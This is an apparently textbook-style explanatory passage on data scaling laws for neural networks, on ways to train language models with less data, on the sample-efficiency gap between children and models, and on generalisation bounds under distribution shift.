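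Adding the terms for model size and data is an assumption. *Skaling* (2026) uses a formula with separate exponents for the two and an interaction between them, as in Kaplan and colleagues' joint formula. On one full set of training runs, this formula had less than half the additive formula's error when extrapolating to larger datasets. Simple formulas can still extrapolate a long way. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

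### What the exponents mean in practice

Halving the data-limited part of the loss takes $2^{1/\alpha_D}$ times as much data. At an exponent of 0.5, that is four times as much, as in Hoeffding's inequality. Most measured exponents are smaller, and small differences between them matter a great deal:

| Task | Exponent | Irreducible term in the fit? | Data needed to halve the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
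| Word-level language models (Hestness and colleagues) | 0.0656 | No | about 39,000 times |
| Transformer language models (Kaplan and colleagues) | 0.095 | No | about 1,500 times |
| Translation, best network for each sample (Hestness and colleagues) | 0.128 | No | about 220 times |
| Translation, networks of fixed size (Hestness and colleagues) | 0.30 and 0.36 | Yes | 10 and 7 times |
| Image classification (Hestness and colleagues) | 0.309 | No | about 9 times |
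| Transformer language models (Hoffmann and colleagues) | 0.28 | Yes | about 12 times |
| The same models, refitted (Besiroglu and colleagues) | 0.37 | Yes | about 6.5 times |

Each halving of the data-limited loss also multiplies the data required. At an exponent of 0.28, reducing the loss from 0.2 to 0.1 nats takes about 12 times the data, and reducing it from 0.2 to 0.05 takes about 140 times.

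**Exponents from fits with and without an irreducible term are not directly comparable.** Without the term, the exponent describes the whole loss, including the part that no amount of data can remove. Suppose that the true exponent is 0.28 and that a third of the current loss is data-limited. Increasing the data by 1 per cent then lowers the total loss by only about 0.093 per cent. A pure power law fitted to that part of the curve would have an exponent of about 0.093, almost exactly Kaplan and colleagues' figure. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* that the missing term may explain that figure. The estimates of 1,500 times and 12 times as much data therefore differ partly because the first is for halving the total loss and the second is for halving only the data-limited part.

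Čadež and Kim (2025), in *Neural Scaling Laws for Deep Regression*, trained networks to estimate three physical quantities from simulated images of a magnetic material and found exponents of about 1 to 2. At an exponent of 1, doubling the data halves the error. Small exponents are therefore not a general property of neural networks, so the small exponents for language need an explanation.

### Predicting the exponent from the statistics of text

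*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) calculates the exponent for language from two measurable properties of text. The idea is that more data lets a model use words from further back. If a story begins with a dog called Max, that name may help predict a word forty tokens later, but the connection between tokens that far apart is weak on average, so a model needs a lot of text to detect it. The derivation has four steps.

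1. Let $H_n$ be the lowest loss that any predictor could reach using only the previous *n* tokens. It falls towards a limit $H_\infty$ as *n* grows, and the derivation assumes that the remainder shrinks as a power law: $H_n-H_\infty\propto n^{-\gamma}$. A small γ means that distant context helps only slowly.
2. For each pair of tokens, count how often they occur *n* places apart, and subtract how often they would do so if they were independent. The strongest correlation in the resulting table also shrinks with distance, in proportion to $n^{-\beta}$.
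3. Counts from a sample of *D* tokens have random errors proportional to $1/\sqrt{D}$. A correlation stands out only if it is larger than this noise, so the greatest usable distance is where $n^{-\beta}$ is about $1/\sqrt{D}$. Solving for *n* gives $n^*\propto D^{1/(2\beta)}$.
4. If the model makes good use of all the tokens within that distance, its loss is close to $H_{n^*}$. Substituting $n^*$ into the formula from step 1 gives

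$$L(D)-H_\infty\propto (n^*)^{-\gamma}\propto D^{-\gamma/(2\beta)},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \alpha_D=\frac{\gamma}{2\beta}$$

The square root in step 3 is the same as the one in Hoeffding's inequality, and on its own it would give an exponent of 0.5. The exponent for language is lower because γ is much smaller than β, meaning that correlations fade quickly with distance while the benefit of longer context grows slowly.

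Cagnetta and colleagues tested the formula on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, and WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They measured β by counting pairs of tokens. They could not measure γ this way, because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with their length. Instead, they estimated it from how a trained model's loss fell as the context got longer. Different architectures gave consistent values of γ.

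| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| γ (benefit of longer context) | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| β (fading of correlations) | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Measured exponent, first eight points (95% interval) | 0.173–0.185 | 0.147–0.161 |

For TinyStories, doubling the usable distance takes about 3.4 times as much text and removes about a fifth of the reducible loss. Halving the reducible loss requires increasing that distance by a factor of about 8.4, which takes about 42 times as much text.

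Another test used the loss at each context length separately. These curves look quite different because a model needs more data before tokens further back become useful. When Cagnetta and colleagues rescaled them using their values of γ and β, the curves almost overlapped, which is less likely to happen by chance than a match between two exponents. One Llama-style model was a partial exception, because its curves matched best with a β of 0.6 to 0.7, although its overall exponent still agreed with the prediction.

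Step 4 depends on the assumption that the model quickly learns to use the tokens within its reach. If it learned more slowly than γ/(2β), that slower rate would set the exponent instead. For contexts of up to 12 tokens, the measured rates were all faster than γ/(2β). Cagnetta and colleagues expect the assumption to fail for shallow networks and for models that only count word sequences.

The usable distance in these experiments was only a few tens of tokens, while current models process contexts of over 100,000, so the assumption in step 1 may not hold exactly over such lengths. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) examined how loss falls with context length in four larger models and found that the initial fall was faster than a power law for Llama 3.2 and Qwen3. Cagnetta and colleagues fitted their learning curves without subtracting an irreducible loss, so their exponents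 of 0.14 to 0.19 are not directly comparable with Hoffmann and colleagues' 0.28.

### Rare skills and the dimension of the data

Another explanation is that much of what a model needs to know comes up rarely. In Hutter's model, from *Learning Curve Theory* (2021), each example contains a single feature, and the learner gets a new example right only if it has seen that feature before. If feature *k* has probability $f_k$, the expected error after *D* examples is the probability that the next feature is one the learner has never seen:

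$$\sum_{k}f_k(1-f_k)^D$$

Suppose that the probability $f_k$ of the *k*th most common feature is proportional to $k^{-(1+a)}$. After *D* examples, the learner has probably seen the features with a probability above about 1/*D*, which are roughly the $D^{1/(1+a)}$ most common ones. The total probability of the rest is proportional to $D^{-a/(1+a)}$, so the exponent is *a*/(1 + *a*). It is 0.5 when *a* = 1, but only about 0.09 when *a* = 0.1, because rare features then make up much more of the total probability.

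Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, extended this idea from features to skills. They suggested that networks learn skills as separate units, starting with the ones used most often. Each skill can appear suddenly while the average loss falls smoothly. When they used a language model's gradients to sort its predictions into skills, the skills' frequencies roughly followed a power law consistent with the measured exponent, though they called this finding tentative. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model predicts the exponent for model size well but usually underestimates the one for training steps. Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, also support the role of frequency. They derived power laws from word frequencies and matched them to real text, but their result concerns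 the model's width rather than the amount of data.

A third explanation is based on the dimension of the data. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, treated a network as fitting a smooth function on a *d*-dimensional surface within the much larger space of possible inputs. If *N* parameters divide this surface into about *N* regions, each region is about $N^{-1/d}$ wide. Approximating a smooth curve by a straight line within a region leaves an error proportional to the width squared, and the loss squares that error, which gives an exponent of about 4/*d*. Applying the same argument to the spacing between *D* examples suggests that α_D is also about 4/*d*. An exponent of 0.28 would then mean about 14 dimensions. Sharma and Kaplan confirmed their formula for model size on artificial tasks where they could control *d*.

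The magnet experiment partly supports this account. If the images varied only with the three physical quantities, *d* would be 3 and the exponent about 1.3, which is within the range that Čadež and Kim measured. But the exponent differed between the three quantities, even though the images were the same, and it tended to rise with the size of the network, so the dimension of the inputs cannot be the whole explanation. Dimension is also harder to measure for text, because tokens are discrete. Researchers must first represent them numerically, and the result may depend on the representation they choose.

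A good fit to a power law does little to distinguish between these explanations. *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Novikov, 2026) shows that three different mechanisms produce curves of the same shape. A learner can follow a power law even when all situations are equally common, if each new one becomes harder to master as the learner improves. Cagnetta and colleagues' separate measurements of γ and β are therefore valuable, because the exponent calculated from them could have turned out to be wrong.

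### The argument that the exponent is always about one third

Liu and Gore argue that, late in training, the statistics of the text change the constant *B* but have little effect on the exponent α_D, which stays near 1/3. They attribute this to softmax, which can produce a probability of exactly one only if the scores are infinitely far apart. To predict a nearly certain token, the model therefore has to keep increasing the scale of its scores, but the gradient driving that increase shrinks as the prediction improves.

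Liu and colleagues worked this out for a one-layer model whose scores have scale *s*. On most inputs, one score is clearly the highest and the loss soon becomes tiny, but on a fraction of inputs proportional to 1/*s*, the top scores are nearly tied. The average loss is therefore proportional to 1/*s*, and its slope to 1/*s*². Gradient descent increases *s* at a rate proportional to that slope, so *s*³ grows in proportion to training time, and the loss falls as training time to the power −1/3. If training makes one pass through the data in batches of constant size, training time is proportional to *D*, so α_D is also 1/3.

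They then tested this on the Pythia models, whose developers published copies from many stages of training. Fits to four of these models, with the exponent left free, gave values between 0.31 and 0.37, and the OLMo models behaved similarly. Hoffmann and colleagues' 0.28 and the refitted 0.37 lie on either side of 1/3. This is good evidence for an exponent near 1/3 in large language models, but these models all learned from broad mixtures of text. Showing that the exponent does not depend on the data would require models trained on very different kinds of text.

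Liu and Gore suggest that each theory could be right at a different stage of training. Early on, a model's predictions are spread over many tokens, softmax has less effect, and the exponent depends on the text. Later, the predictions become more confident and the 1/3 law applies. The theories may also differ in a simpler way, by describing the effects of different changes. Cagnetta and colleagues trained for many passes over each sample and chose the best number of passes, so they measured the effect of having more distinct text. The 1/3 law describes the effect of taking more training steps, which coincides with having more text only if training makes a single pass over the text.

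Experiments could separate these possibilities. Researchers could train models on texts with very different values of γ and β until the predictions are confident, then subtract the irreducible loss in the same way for each. If the exponents still followed γ/(2β), the statistics of the text would matter even late in training, while exponents near 1/3 for every text would favour Liu and Gore's explanation. Researchers could also hold the number of distinct tokens fixed and add more steps, though this raises the separate question of how much models can learn from repeated data. For now, an exponent of about 0.3 seems the better guide for a large model trained on its data once, because researchers have measured it in that setting.

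### The laws apply to test data from the training distribution

All these laws describe loss on new data from *P*. Hestness and colleagues shuffled their data so that every sample would have a similar distribution, and mostly tested on held-out examples from the same source. Even *E* depends on *P*, since some kinds of text are harder to predict than others. The scaling law contains no term for the change from *P* to *Q*.

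Kaplan and colleagues tested their models on books, Wikipedia and other web pages as well as on text from the training source. As the models grew and improved on the training source, they improved on the other texts too, but their loss on those texts stayed higher by a roughly constant amount. The law can't be used to calculate this gap in advance for another distribution. The texts were also all fairly ordinary kinds of writing, and the law gives no reason to expect the gap to stay constant for data much further from *P*.

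## Getting by with fewer examples

Data scaling laws usually assume that developers can always find new text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that each year the supply of web text grows by about 3 per cent, while the computing power used for pretraining (the first and most general stage of training a language model) grows about fourfold. Developers who run short of text can reuse the data they have, train on it differently, choose it more carefully, or give the network some knowledge in advance.

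### Repeating and paraphrasing text

The simplest remedy is to train on the same text several times. Each full pass is an epoch. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, measured how much this helps. They trained language models on *D* fresh tokens plus *D′* derived tokens, which were either repeats or paraphrases of the fresh ones. They gave each derived token a value η, from 0 for useless to 1 for as good as new. The effective amount of data is then

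$$D_{\text{eff}}=D+\eta D'$$

The sum $D+\eta D'$ replaces $D$ in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, so the data term becomes $B/(D+\eta D')^{\alpha_D}$. With 10 billion fresh tokens, 30 billion repeated ones and an $\eta$ of 0.7, a model should reach the same loss as with 31 billion fresh tokens.

η falls as derived tokens accumulate, because the fresh text holds a limited amount of information about *P* and each pass leaves less of it to learn. Showing a network the same twenty cats a thousand times will not teach it about a missing breed. Let *r* = *D′*/*D*, which for repetition is the number of extra epochs. Qin and colleagues' formula is

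$$\eta=\frac{r^*}{r}\left(1-e^{-r/r^*}\right)$$

When *r* is small, η is close to 1. As *r* grows, $\eta D'$ levels off at $r^*D$, so even endless reuse can add the equivalent of at most $r^*$ times the fresh text.

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) proposed an earlier version of this rule, with one ceiling for all models and datasets. From experiments with up to 8.7 billion parameters and 900 billion tokens, they estimated $r^*$ at about 15, so repeating a dataset endlessly would be worth no more than a fresh dataset 16 times as large. Data repeated for only a few epochs worked almost as well as fresh data. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens finished with a loss only 0.5 per cent higher than one trained for a single epoch on 178 billion tokens.

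Qin and colleagues found that the ceiling varies, and that a constant one fits their results markedly worse. They used

$$r^*=C\left(\frac{D}{N}\right)^{\rho}N^{\sigma}$$

where *N* is the number of parameters and *C*, ρ and σ are fitted constants. For repetition, ρ is −0.42 and σ is −0.41. Multiplying this out gives $r^*\propto D^{-0.42}N^{0.01}$, so the ceiling depends almost entirely on the amount of fresh text. With ten times as much text, $r^*$ falls to 38 per cent of its former value. A plausible reason is that a large corpus already contains the common patterns many times over, in different sentences, which leaves less for repetition to add. The exponents are uncertain, however, with 95 per cent intervals of −0.71 to −0.15 for ρ and −0.55 to −0.35 for σ.

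These are the approximate ceilings that the fitted constants give at 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla:

| Model size | $r^*$ for repetition | $r^*$ for paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million parameters | 14 | 35 |
| 600 million parameters | 4 | 0.7 |
| 7 billion parameters (extrapolated) | 1.5 | 0.03 |

For the model with 600 million parameters, four epochs are worth about 3.1 epochs of fresh text, and sixteen are worth about 4.9.

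To make the paraphrases, Qin and colleagues had a 1.7-billion-parameter language model rewrite each document up to 16 times, for example as a table or a list of frequently asked questions. At 20 tokens per parameter, paraphrasing was clearly better than repetition for models below about 50 million parameters and clearly worse above about 190 million. A stronger paraphrasing model might do better, since a large network may have little to learn from text that a small one wrote.

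The experiments covered models of 14 million to 600 million parameters, 30 million to 30 billion fresh tokens, and up to 120 billion derived tokens. Extrapolating beyond that range, Qin and colleagues recommend four epochs only for models of about 3 billion parameters at around 20 tokens per parameter, and fewer for larger models or datasets. They expect paraphrasing to be ineffective for models of 7 billion parameters or more, or with four times the usual amount of data.

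Those limits may be too strict. Muennighoff and colleagues trained an 8.7-billion-parameter model for four epochs and measured a loss 0.5 per cent higher than with fresh text, whereas the newer formula predicts about 2 per cent. The two groups used different text and training settings, so the comparison is loose. Still, a measurement on a large model should count for more than an extrapolation from models less than a tenth of its size.

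### Better training on a fixed dataset

Extra epochs can do harm, which neither formula allows for. Muennighoff and colleagues saw the loss start rising partway through training for some models, including ones trained for 44 epochs. Kim and colleagues trained models on only 200 million tokens of web text, with no limit on computing. With ordinary settings, too many epochs led to overfitting, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

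Weak regularisation caused much of the problem. Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step, which makes it harder for a network to keep the large, finely tuned weights that memorising requires. Developers usually set weight decay to 0.1, but Kim and colleagues found that 3.2 was best for their two largest models. With the right setting for each model, the loss fell steadily as models grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43 nats per token.

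They did better still with ensembles, which are groups of separately trained networks whose predictions are averaged. The members differed only in their starting parameters and the order of their data, but one explanation for the improvement is that each happens to learn different useful features. An ensemble of just three 300-million-parameter models had a lower loss than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. Ensembles worked best when their members were slightly overfitted, with twice as many epochs and half as much weight decay as the best single model.

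To express these gains as a saving in data, Kim and colleagues worked out how many tokens the ordinary method would need to reach the same loss:

| Method, with 200 million tokens | Saving in data | How they obtained it |
|---|---|---|
| One model with 1.4 billion parameters, strong weight decay | 2.09 times | Trained model |
| The same method, with unlimited model size | 2.29 times | Estimated limit |
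| Ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each | 3.75 times | Trained models |
| Unlimited number and size of models | 5.17 times | Estimated limit |

The 5.17-fold saving that the paper highlights is thus an extrapolation, but the 3.75-fold saving is already large. It also requires a lot of computation, because it uses seven billion parameters to learn from 200 million tokens. Some of that computation can be avoided when the model is in use. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight small models generate text, then trained one small model on this text and the original data. The single model kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's improvement.

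The savings were similar across datasets of 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens. The fitted data exponents for all the methods were 0.23 to 0.24, so better training lowered the curve without making it steeper, much as changes of architecture did in Hestness and colleagues' experiments. If that continues at larger scales, the saving will remain a constant factor. However, this prediction relies on limits estimated from other estimated limits, and current models train on thousands of times more text than these experiments used.

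*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) added another kind of regularisation, which hides random tokens in a copy of each passage and trains the model to predict the next token from both the intact and the damaged version. A model that has memorised a passage by relying on one rare name can't use that clue when the name is hidden. With 100 million tokens and strong weight decay already in use, the method lowered the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 3.347 to 3.317. The gain was smaller for smaller models. Xu and colleagues estimate that the method helps about as much as training on 1.3 times as much data.

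They also found that the penalty for having little data grows with model size. Hoffmann and colleagues' additive formula cannot represent this because it has separate terms for model size and data. Qin and colleagues' formula keeps the additive form, which is a reason for caution about their extrapolations too.

### Choosing which examples to use

Some training examples are more informative than others. A network probably learns less from its ten-thousandth photograph of a tabby on a sofa than from its first photograph of a hairless cat. Data pruning discards the examples that seem least useful.

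Hutter's model from the previous section, in which the learner only has to see each feature once, shows how much pruning could help. Collecting the *n* most common features at random takes roughly $n^{1+a}$ examples, whereas a perfect selector would keep only *n*, one for each feature. The exponent relating error to the number of examples kept therefore rises from *a*/(1 + *a*) to *a*. When *a* = 1, halving the error takes twice as many examples instead of four times as many. When *a* = 0.1, it takes about 1,000 times as many instead of 2,000. Pruning therefore helps more when a few common cases dominate the data than when much of the error comes from many rare ones.

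Pruning saves computation and, if the selector can work without labels, the cost of labelling. It does not reduce the number of raw examples that someone has to collect, because even a perfect selector has to search the full collection for the examples worth keeping.

In practice, selection methods also have to estimate which examples are useful. *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (Schmidt, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) surveys these methods for language models and finds that no one kind of example is always best. Choosing difficult examples works better when the budget is large, while choosing examples relevant to the task works better under distribution shift. The effect of budget makes sense, because a network gains more from hard cases once it has seen plenty of ordinary ones. In one study the survey describes, how a method represented the examples often mattered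 more than how it chose among them. Gradients worked well as a representation because they reflect both the label and how close an example is to the boundary between classes.

Muennighoff and colleagues tested two common filters, one that removes near-duplicates and one that removes text to which a language model assigns low probability. The filters helped mainly on noisy datasets and did little for clean ones. Some of the benefit that developers attribute to careful selection may therefore come from removing bad data, which is easier than ranking good examples.

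Selection also changes the training distribution. If developers keep only the cat photographs that are hard for a network to classify, the training set will contain a larger share of cats in poor light or strange positions than *P* does. The i.i.d. guarantees then no longer apply directly, and the developers need an unpruned test set to check whether the network still recognises ordinary cats.

### Building in prior knowledge

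A network needs fewer examples if it does not have to learn everything from them. In a fully connected layer, every unit has its own weight for every pixel, so a unit that detects a cat's ear in the top left corner does not help detect one in the bottom right. A convolutional layer slides one small set of weights across the whole image. The network can then detect a pattern anywhere after learning it in one place, so it does not need separate examples for each position.

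In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, a small Inception network, which is convolutional, had a test error of 14 per cent without regularisation, compared with 48 per cent for a fully connected network of similar size. At the exponent of 0.309 that Hestness and colleagues measured for image classification, achieving the same reduction by adding data would take about 50 times as many images. This estimate is very rough, because a fully connected network may have a different exponent and the architectures differ in other ways.

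Data augmentation builds similar knowledge into the training examples. Developers add altered copies that should keep the same label, such as a photograph of a cat flipped left to right or cropped slightly differently. The copies add less information than new photographs because they still show the same cat. Xu and colleagues' hidden tokens are a form of augmentation for text, and their estimated 1.3-fold saving is similarly modest. The alteration also has to preserve the label. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat when turned upside down, but a handwritten 6 can become a 9.

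Pretraining on other data is the most flexible source of prior knowledge. A pretrained language model already represents grammar, facts and common patterns of reasoning, so the fine-tuning examples only have to determine a small adjustment for the task rather than the whole network, as with Lamb and colleagues' judges.

Related data can help even when they look different from the task. Muennighoff and colleagues mixed Python code into the training text, tested the models only on tasks in ordinary language, and found that code could double the effective number of tokens. A developer with too little text in one language may therefore be able to make up part of the shortage with code.

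Kim and colleagues tested their methods on a pretrained model as well. They took Llama 3.2, a model with three billion parameters, and continued its training on mathematical text. Its average score on three mathematics benchmarks was 24.3 per cent at the start. These were the scores afterwards:

| Further training | Average score |
|---|---|
| 4 billion tokens, ordinary settings | 30.6% |
| 4 billion tokens, smaller batches and several epochs | 35.8% |
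| The same, ensemble of eight models | 40.6% |
| 73 billion tokens, ordinary settings | 39.2% |

The reported reduction in data is 17.5-fold. All the models compared started from the same pretrained model, so this figure measures better use of the mathematical text and excludes the saving from pretraining itself. Pretraining replaces scarce examples of the task with a very large number of other examples that are easier to obtain, so it doesn't reduce the total number of examples.

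### How much language people need

People seem to learn language from far less data than language models do. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, report that children process grammar much as adults do by the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words. According to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a LessWrong essay, a 12-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, while the leading language models train on tens of trillions of tokens, a ratio of more than 100,000. The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* gives a ratio of 1,000 between a model trained on a trillion words and a 13-year-old, which implies about a billion words for the child. These last two estimates of children's experience differ by a factor of ten, but both are far smaller than the models' training data.

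BabyLM is an annual competition to train language models on amounts of text closer to a child's experience. Its two main English tracks allow 10 million and 100 million words. One of its tests, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, and a model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Bazin and colleagues compared the best models from the first three years. The highest BLiMP scores were 81 per cent with 10 million words and 86 per cent with 100 million, compared with roughly 90 per cent for individual people.

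These models may not need more text to do well on BLiMP. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that some entries did about as well on it as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The small models are weaker on the rarer constructions that linguists use to argue for innate grammar. Bazin and colleagues report that a model trained on 10 million words scored 65 per cent on these, where guessing gives 50. It scored barely above chance on forming questions, and training on 50 million words did not help.

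Progress in the competition has been slow. In 2025 the organisers limited training to ten passes over the permitted amount of text, because more passes had helped in 2024 and dozens of repetitions are unrealistic for a child. In the 100-million-word track, the best entry averaged 58.4 on language tasks, below the 63.0 of a baseline built from the previous year's winning method. In the smaller track, the winner scored 58.3 and the best baseline 57.3.

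The 2026 scores cover a different set of tests. In *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a model, developed by their autonomous research system, that led the 10-million-word track on 8 September with an overall score of 42.25. The best model from another team scored 41.80. The overall score averages seven language tests with two measures of how closely a model resembles human readers and learners, so it isn't a percentage of human ability. On a test of everyday physical knowledge, where guessing gives 37.5 per cent, the leading models scored between 36 and 41 per cent. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports a best score of 80.75 per cent on English BLiMP in the 2026 challenge at the time of writing.

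People disagree about whether the comparison with humans is fair. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that most of the difference is only apparent. A teenager who learns to drive in a few dozen hours has already spent nearly two decades learning about objects, movement and other people, with a brain shaped by evolution. A network that starts from random parameters has neither advantage. The essay also argues that hardware limits lead developers to use models that are small for the amount of training data, and that larger models would need fewer examples.

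The last argument can account for only a small part of the gap, at least for current methods. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in the comments on the essay, points out that Hoffmann and colleagues' formula limits how much data a larger model can save. If developers have divided their computing power optimally, the model-size term is α_D/α times the data term, or 0.28/0.34 ≈ 0.82. An infinitely large model would remove the model-size term, so the data term could be 1.82 times larger for the same loss. The model would then need about 8.5 times less data ($1.82^{1/0.28}$). Multiplying this by the 5.17-fold saving from Kim and colleagues gives a factor of only about 44, even though it counts some of the benefit twice.

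Data from other senses is also a doubtful explanation. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, replied to the essay that vision probably supplies over 99 per cent of the sensory data reaching the brain, yet people born blind are about as capable as anyone else except where sight is directly relevant. Byrnes says the same is true of people who are both deaf and blind. If the quantity of sensory data explained human learning, both groups should be at a severe disadvantage.

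Evolution is harder to rule out. The human genome has about three billion base pairs, or less than a gigabyte of information, so it can't contain anything like the trillions of words that children do without. It could still encode a prior that favours the right functions. Such a prior may take little space to describe and, under the PAC-Bayes bounds, can greatly reduce the number of examples needed. Bazin and colleagues found that replacing Wikipedia with speech to children made no consistent difference to the models' grammar, which suggests that children's advantage comes more from how they learn than from the words they hear. These results can't separate a better learning algorithm from a better starting point, and evolution could have provided both.

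## What can be guaranteed when the test distribution differs

Suppose night photographs make up 1 per cent of the training data and 50 per cent of the test data. Night photographs look the same in both sets, as do daytime ones, and the same rule determines the labels. A network that gets every daytime photograph right and every night photograph wrong has an error of 1 per cent under *P* and 50 per cent under *Q*.

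More training data can fix this, because some of the extra photographs will show night scenes. An error of 0.02 per cent under *P* would be low enough, because even if every mistake fell on a night photograph, the network would get only 2 per cent of night photographs wrong, which is 1 per cent of *Q*. Developers who want at most 1 per cent error under *Q* can therefore use the VC bound for matching distributions with a permitted error of 0.02 per cent. For a flat boundary through 100 measurements, this raises the required sample from 836,000 photographs to about 65 million. Dividing the permitted error by 50 multiplies the sample by 50, and a logarithm in the bound raises that factor to 77. If the developers could train on photographs from *Q* instead, 836,000 would be enough.

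### The weight ratio

Aaronson and colleagues generalise this calculation with a quantity called the weight ratio:

$$w(\varepsilon)=\inf_{E:\,Q(E)\ge\varepsilon}\frac{P(E)}{Q(E)}$$

Here *E* ranges over all sets of inputs that have a probability of at least ε under *Q*. The ratio is small if some kind of input is fairly common under *Q* but rare under *P*. The night photographs have a probability of 0.01 under *P* and 0.5 under *Q*, which gives a ratio of 0.02, and no other set gives a lower one. The ratio is never above 1, because the set of all inputs has probability 1 under both distributions.

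The theorem assumes that one rule in the hypothesis class *H* labels every input correctly under both distributions. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function in *H* that fits *m* examples from *P* has an error of at most ε under *Q*, provided that

$$m\ge\frac{C\,d_{VC}}{\varepsilon\,w(\varepsilon)}\log\frac{1}{\delta\,\varepsilon\,w(\varepsilon)}$$

where *C* is a constant. The proof takes *E* to be the set of inputs that a function gets wrong. If *E* has a probability of at least ε under *Q*, it has a probability of at least ε*w*(ε) under *P*, by the definition of the ratio. The VC bound, with ε*w*(ε) in place of ε, then ensures that such a function will probably get at least one training example wrong.

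The threshold ε matters when *Q* contains a few inputs of an entirely new kind. Suppose that photographs of snow make up 0.5 per cent of the test data and none of the training data. At ε = 1 per cent, any set large enough to count must also contain other photographs, so the ratio is about 0.5 and the required sample only a little more than doubles. At ε = 0.5 per cent, the snow photographs are a large enough set by themselves. The ratio is then zero and the required sample is infinite, so there is no guarantee. Aaronson and colleagues acknowledge that most of the cases people care about are like this, since test data often contain inputs that never occur in training.

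The guarantee also weakens if the training error cannot reach zero. Ben-David (2012) points out in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* that dividing by the weight ratio magnifies any remaining error. If the ratio is 0.02 and noisy labels leave a 2 per cent error under *P*, the guarantee allows an error of 100 per cent under *Q*.

### A bound that adds a penalty for the shift

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound that adds a penalty to the error instead of multiplying it. For the 0–1 loss and every function *h* in *H*,

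$$R_Q(h)\le R_P(h)+\tfrac12\,d(P,Q)+\lambda$$

The first term is the error under the training distribution. The second measures how different the inputs are, as far as functions in *H* can detect:

$$d(P,Q)=2\sup_{h,h'\in H}\left|P(h\neq h')-Q(h\neq h')\right|$$

For example, two functions that disagree only about night photographs disagree on 1 per cent of *P* and 50 per cent of *Q*. If *H* contains such a pair, ½*d* is 0.49.

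The last term, λ, is the lowest total error that a single function in *H* can have on the two distributions, $\min_{g\in H}[R_P(g)+R_Q(g)]$. It is near zero if some function does well on both. If all the labels swap between training and testing, every function's two errors add up to 1, so λ is 1 and the bound is vacuous even though *d* is zero.

The proof compares *h* with *g*, the best function for both distributions.

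1. When *h* gets a test case wrong, either *g* is wrong too or the two disagree. So $R_Q(h)\le R_Q(g)+Q(h\neq g)$.
2. By the definition of *d*, the two functions disagree under *Q* at most ½*d* more often than under *P*.
3. When they disagree under *P*, at least one of them is wrong, so $P(h\neq g)\le R_P(h)+R_P(g)$.
4. Adding these up gives $R_P(h)+\tfrac12 d(P,Q)$ plus the two errors of *g*, which together are λ.

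In the day-and-night example, if a network has 1 per cent error under *P*, the additive bound guarantees an error of at most 50 per cent under *Q* (taking λ as zero), which is the worst case. If more data reduces the error under *P* to 0.02 per cent, the additive bound falls only to 49.02 per cent, while the weight ratio guarantees at most 1 per cent. The additive bound does better with the snow photographs, where it adds at most half a percentage point to the error under *P* and needs no threshold.

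Developers can estimate *d* without test labels. They mark each training photograph 0 and each test photograph 1, then train a classifier to tell them apart. The worse the classifier does, the smaller the estimated distance. But the estimate needs an allowance for sampling error. For flat boundaries through 100 measurements, Ben-David and colleagues' allowance is about 22 percentage points even with a million photographs from each distribution. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, found that every bound they tested on image classification was vacuous, and that allowances for finite samples caused much of the looseness. PAC-Bayes methods improved the guarantees greatly.

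λ is a more basic difficulty because it depends on the test labels. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, notes that developers generally cannot estimate it without them. Stavropoulos does remove a different term. The method looks for a predictor *h* such that, for every *f* in *H*, *h* disagrees with *f* on test inputs hardly more often than *f* is wrong in training. This brings the guarantee down to λ plus a version of the distance, with no separate term for training error. If the two distributions are in fact identical and the best function in *H* has a 5 per cent error, the older guarantee is about 15 per cent and the new one about 10. An ordinary guarantee that assumes *P* = *Q* would be about 5.

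In the framework Stavropoulos builds on, a learner may also refuse to give a predictor if the unlabelled test data look too different, but must give one if the test and training inputs have the same distribution. This guards against changes in the inputs but can't detect a change in the labelling rule, so the guarantee still includes λ. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) derives a bound with separate terms for the two kinds of change and gives estimators for both. Without further assumptions, estimating a change in the rule requires some labels from *Q*.

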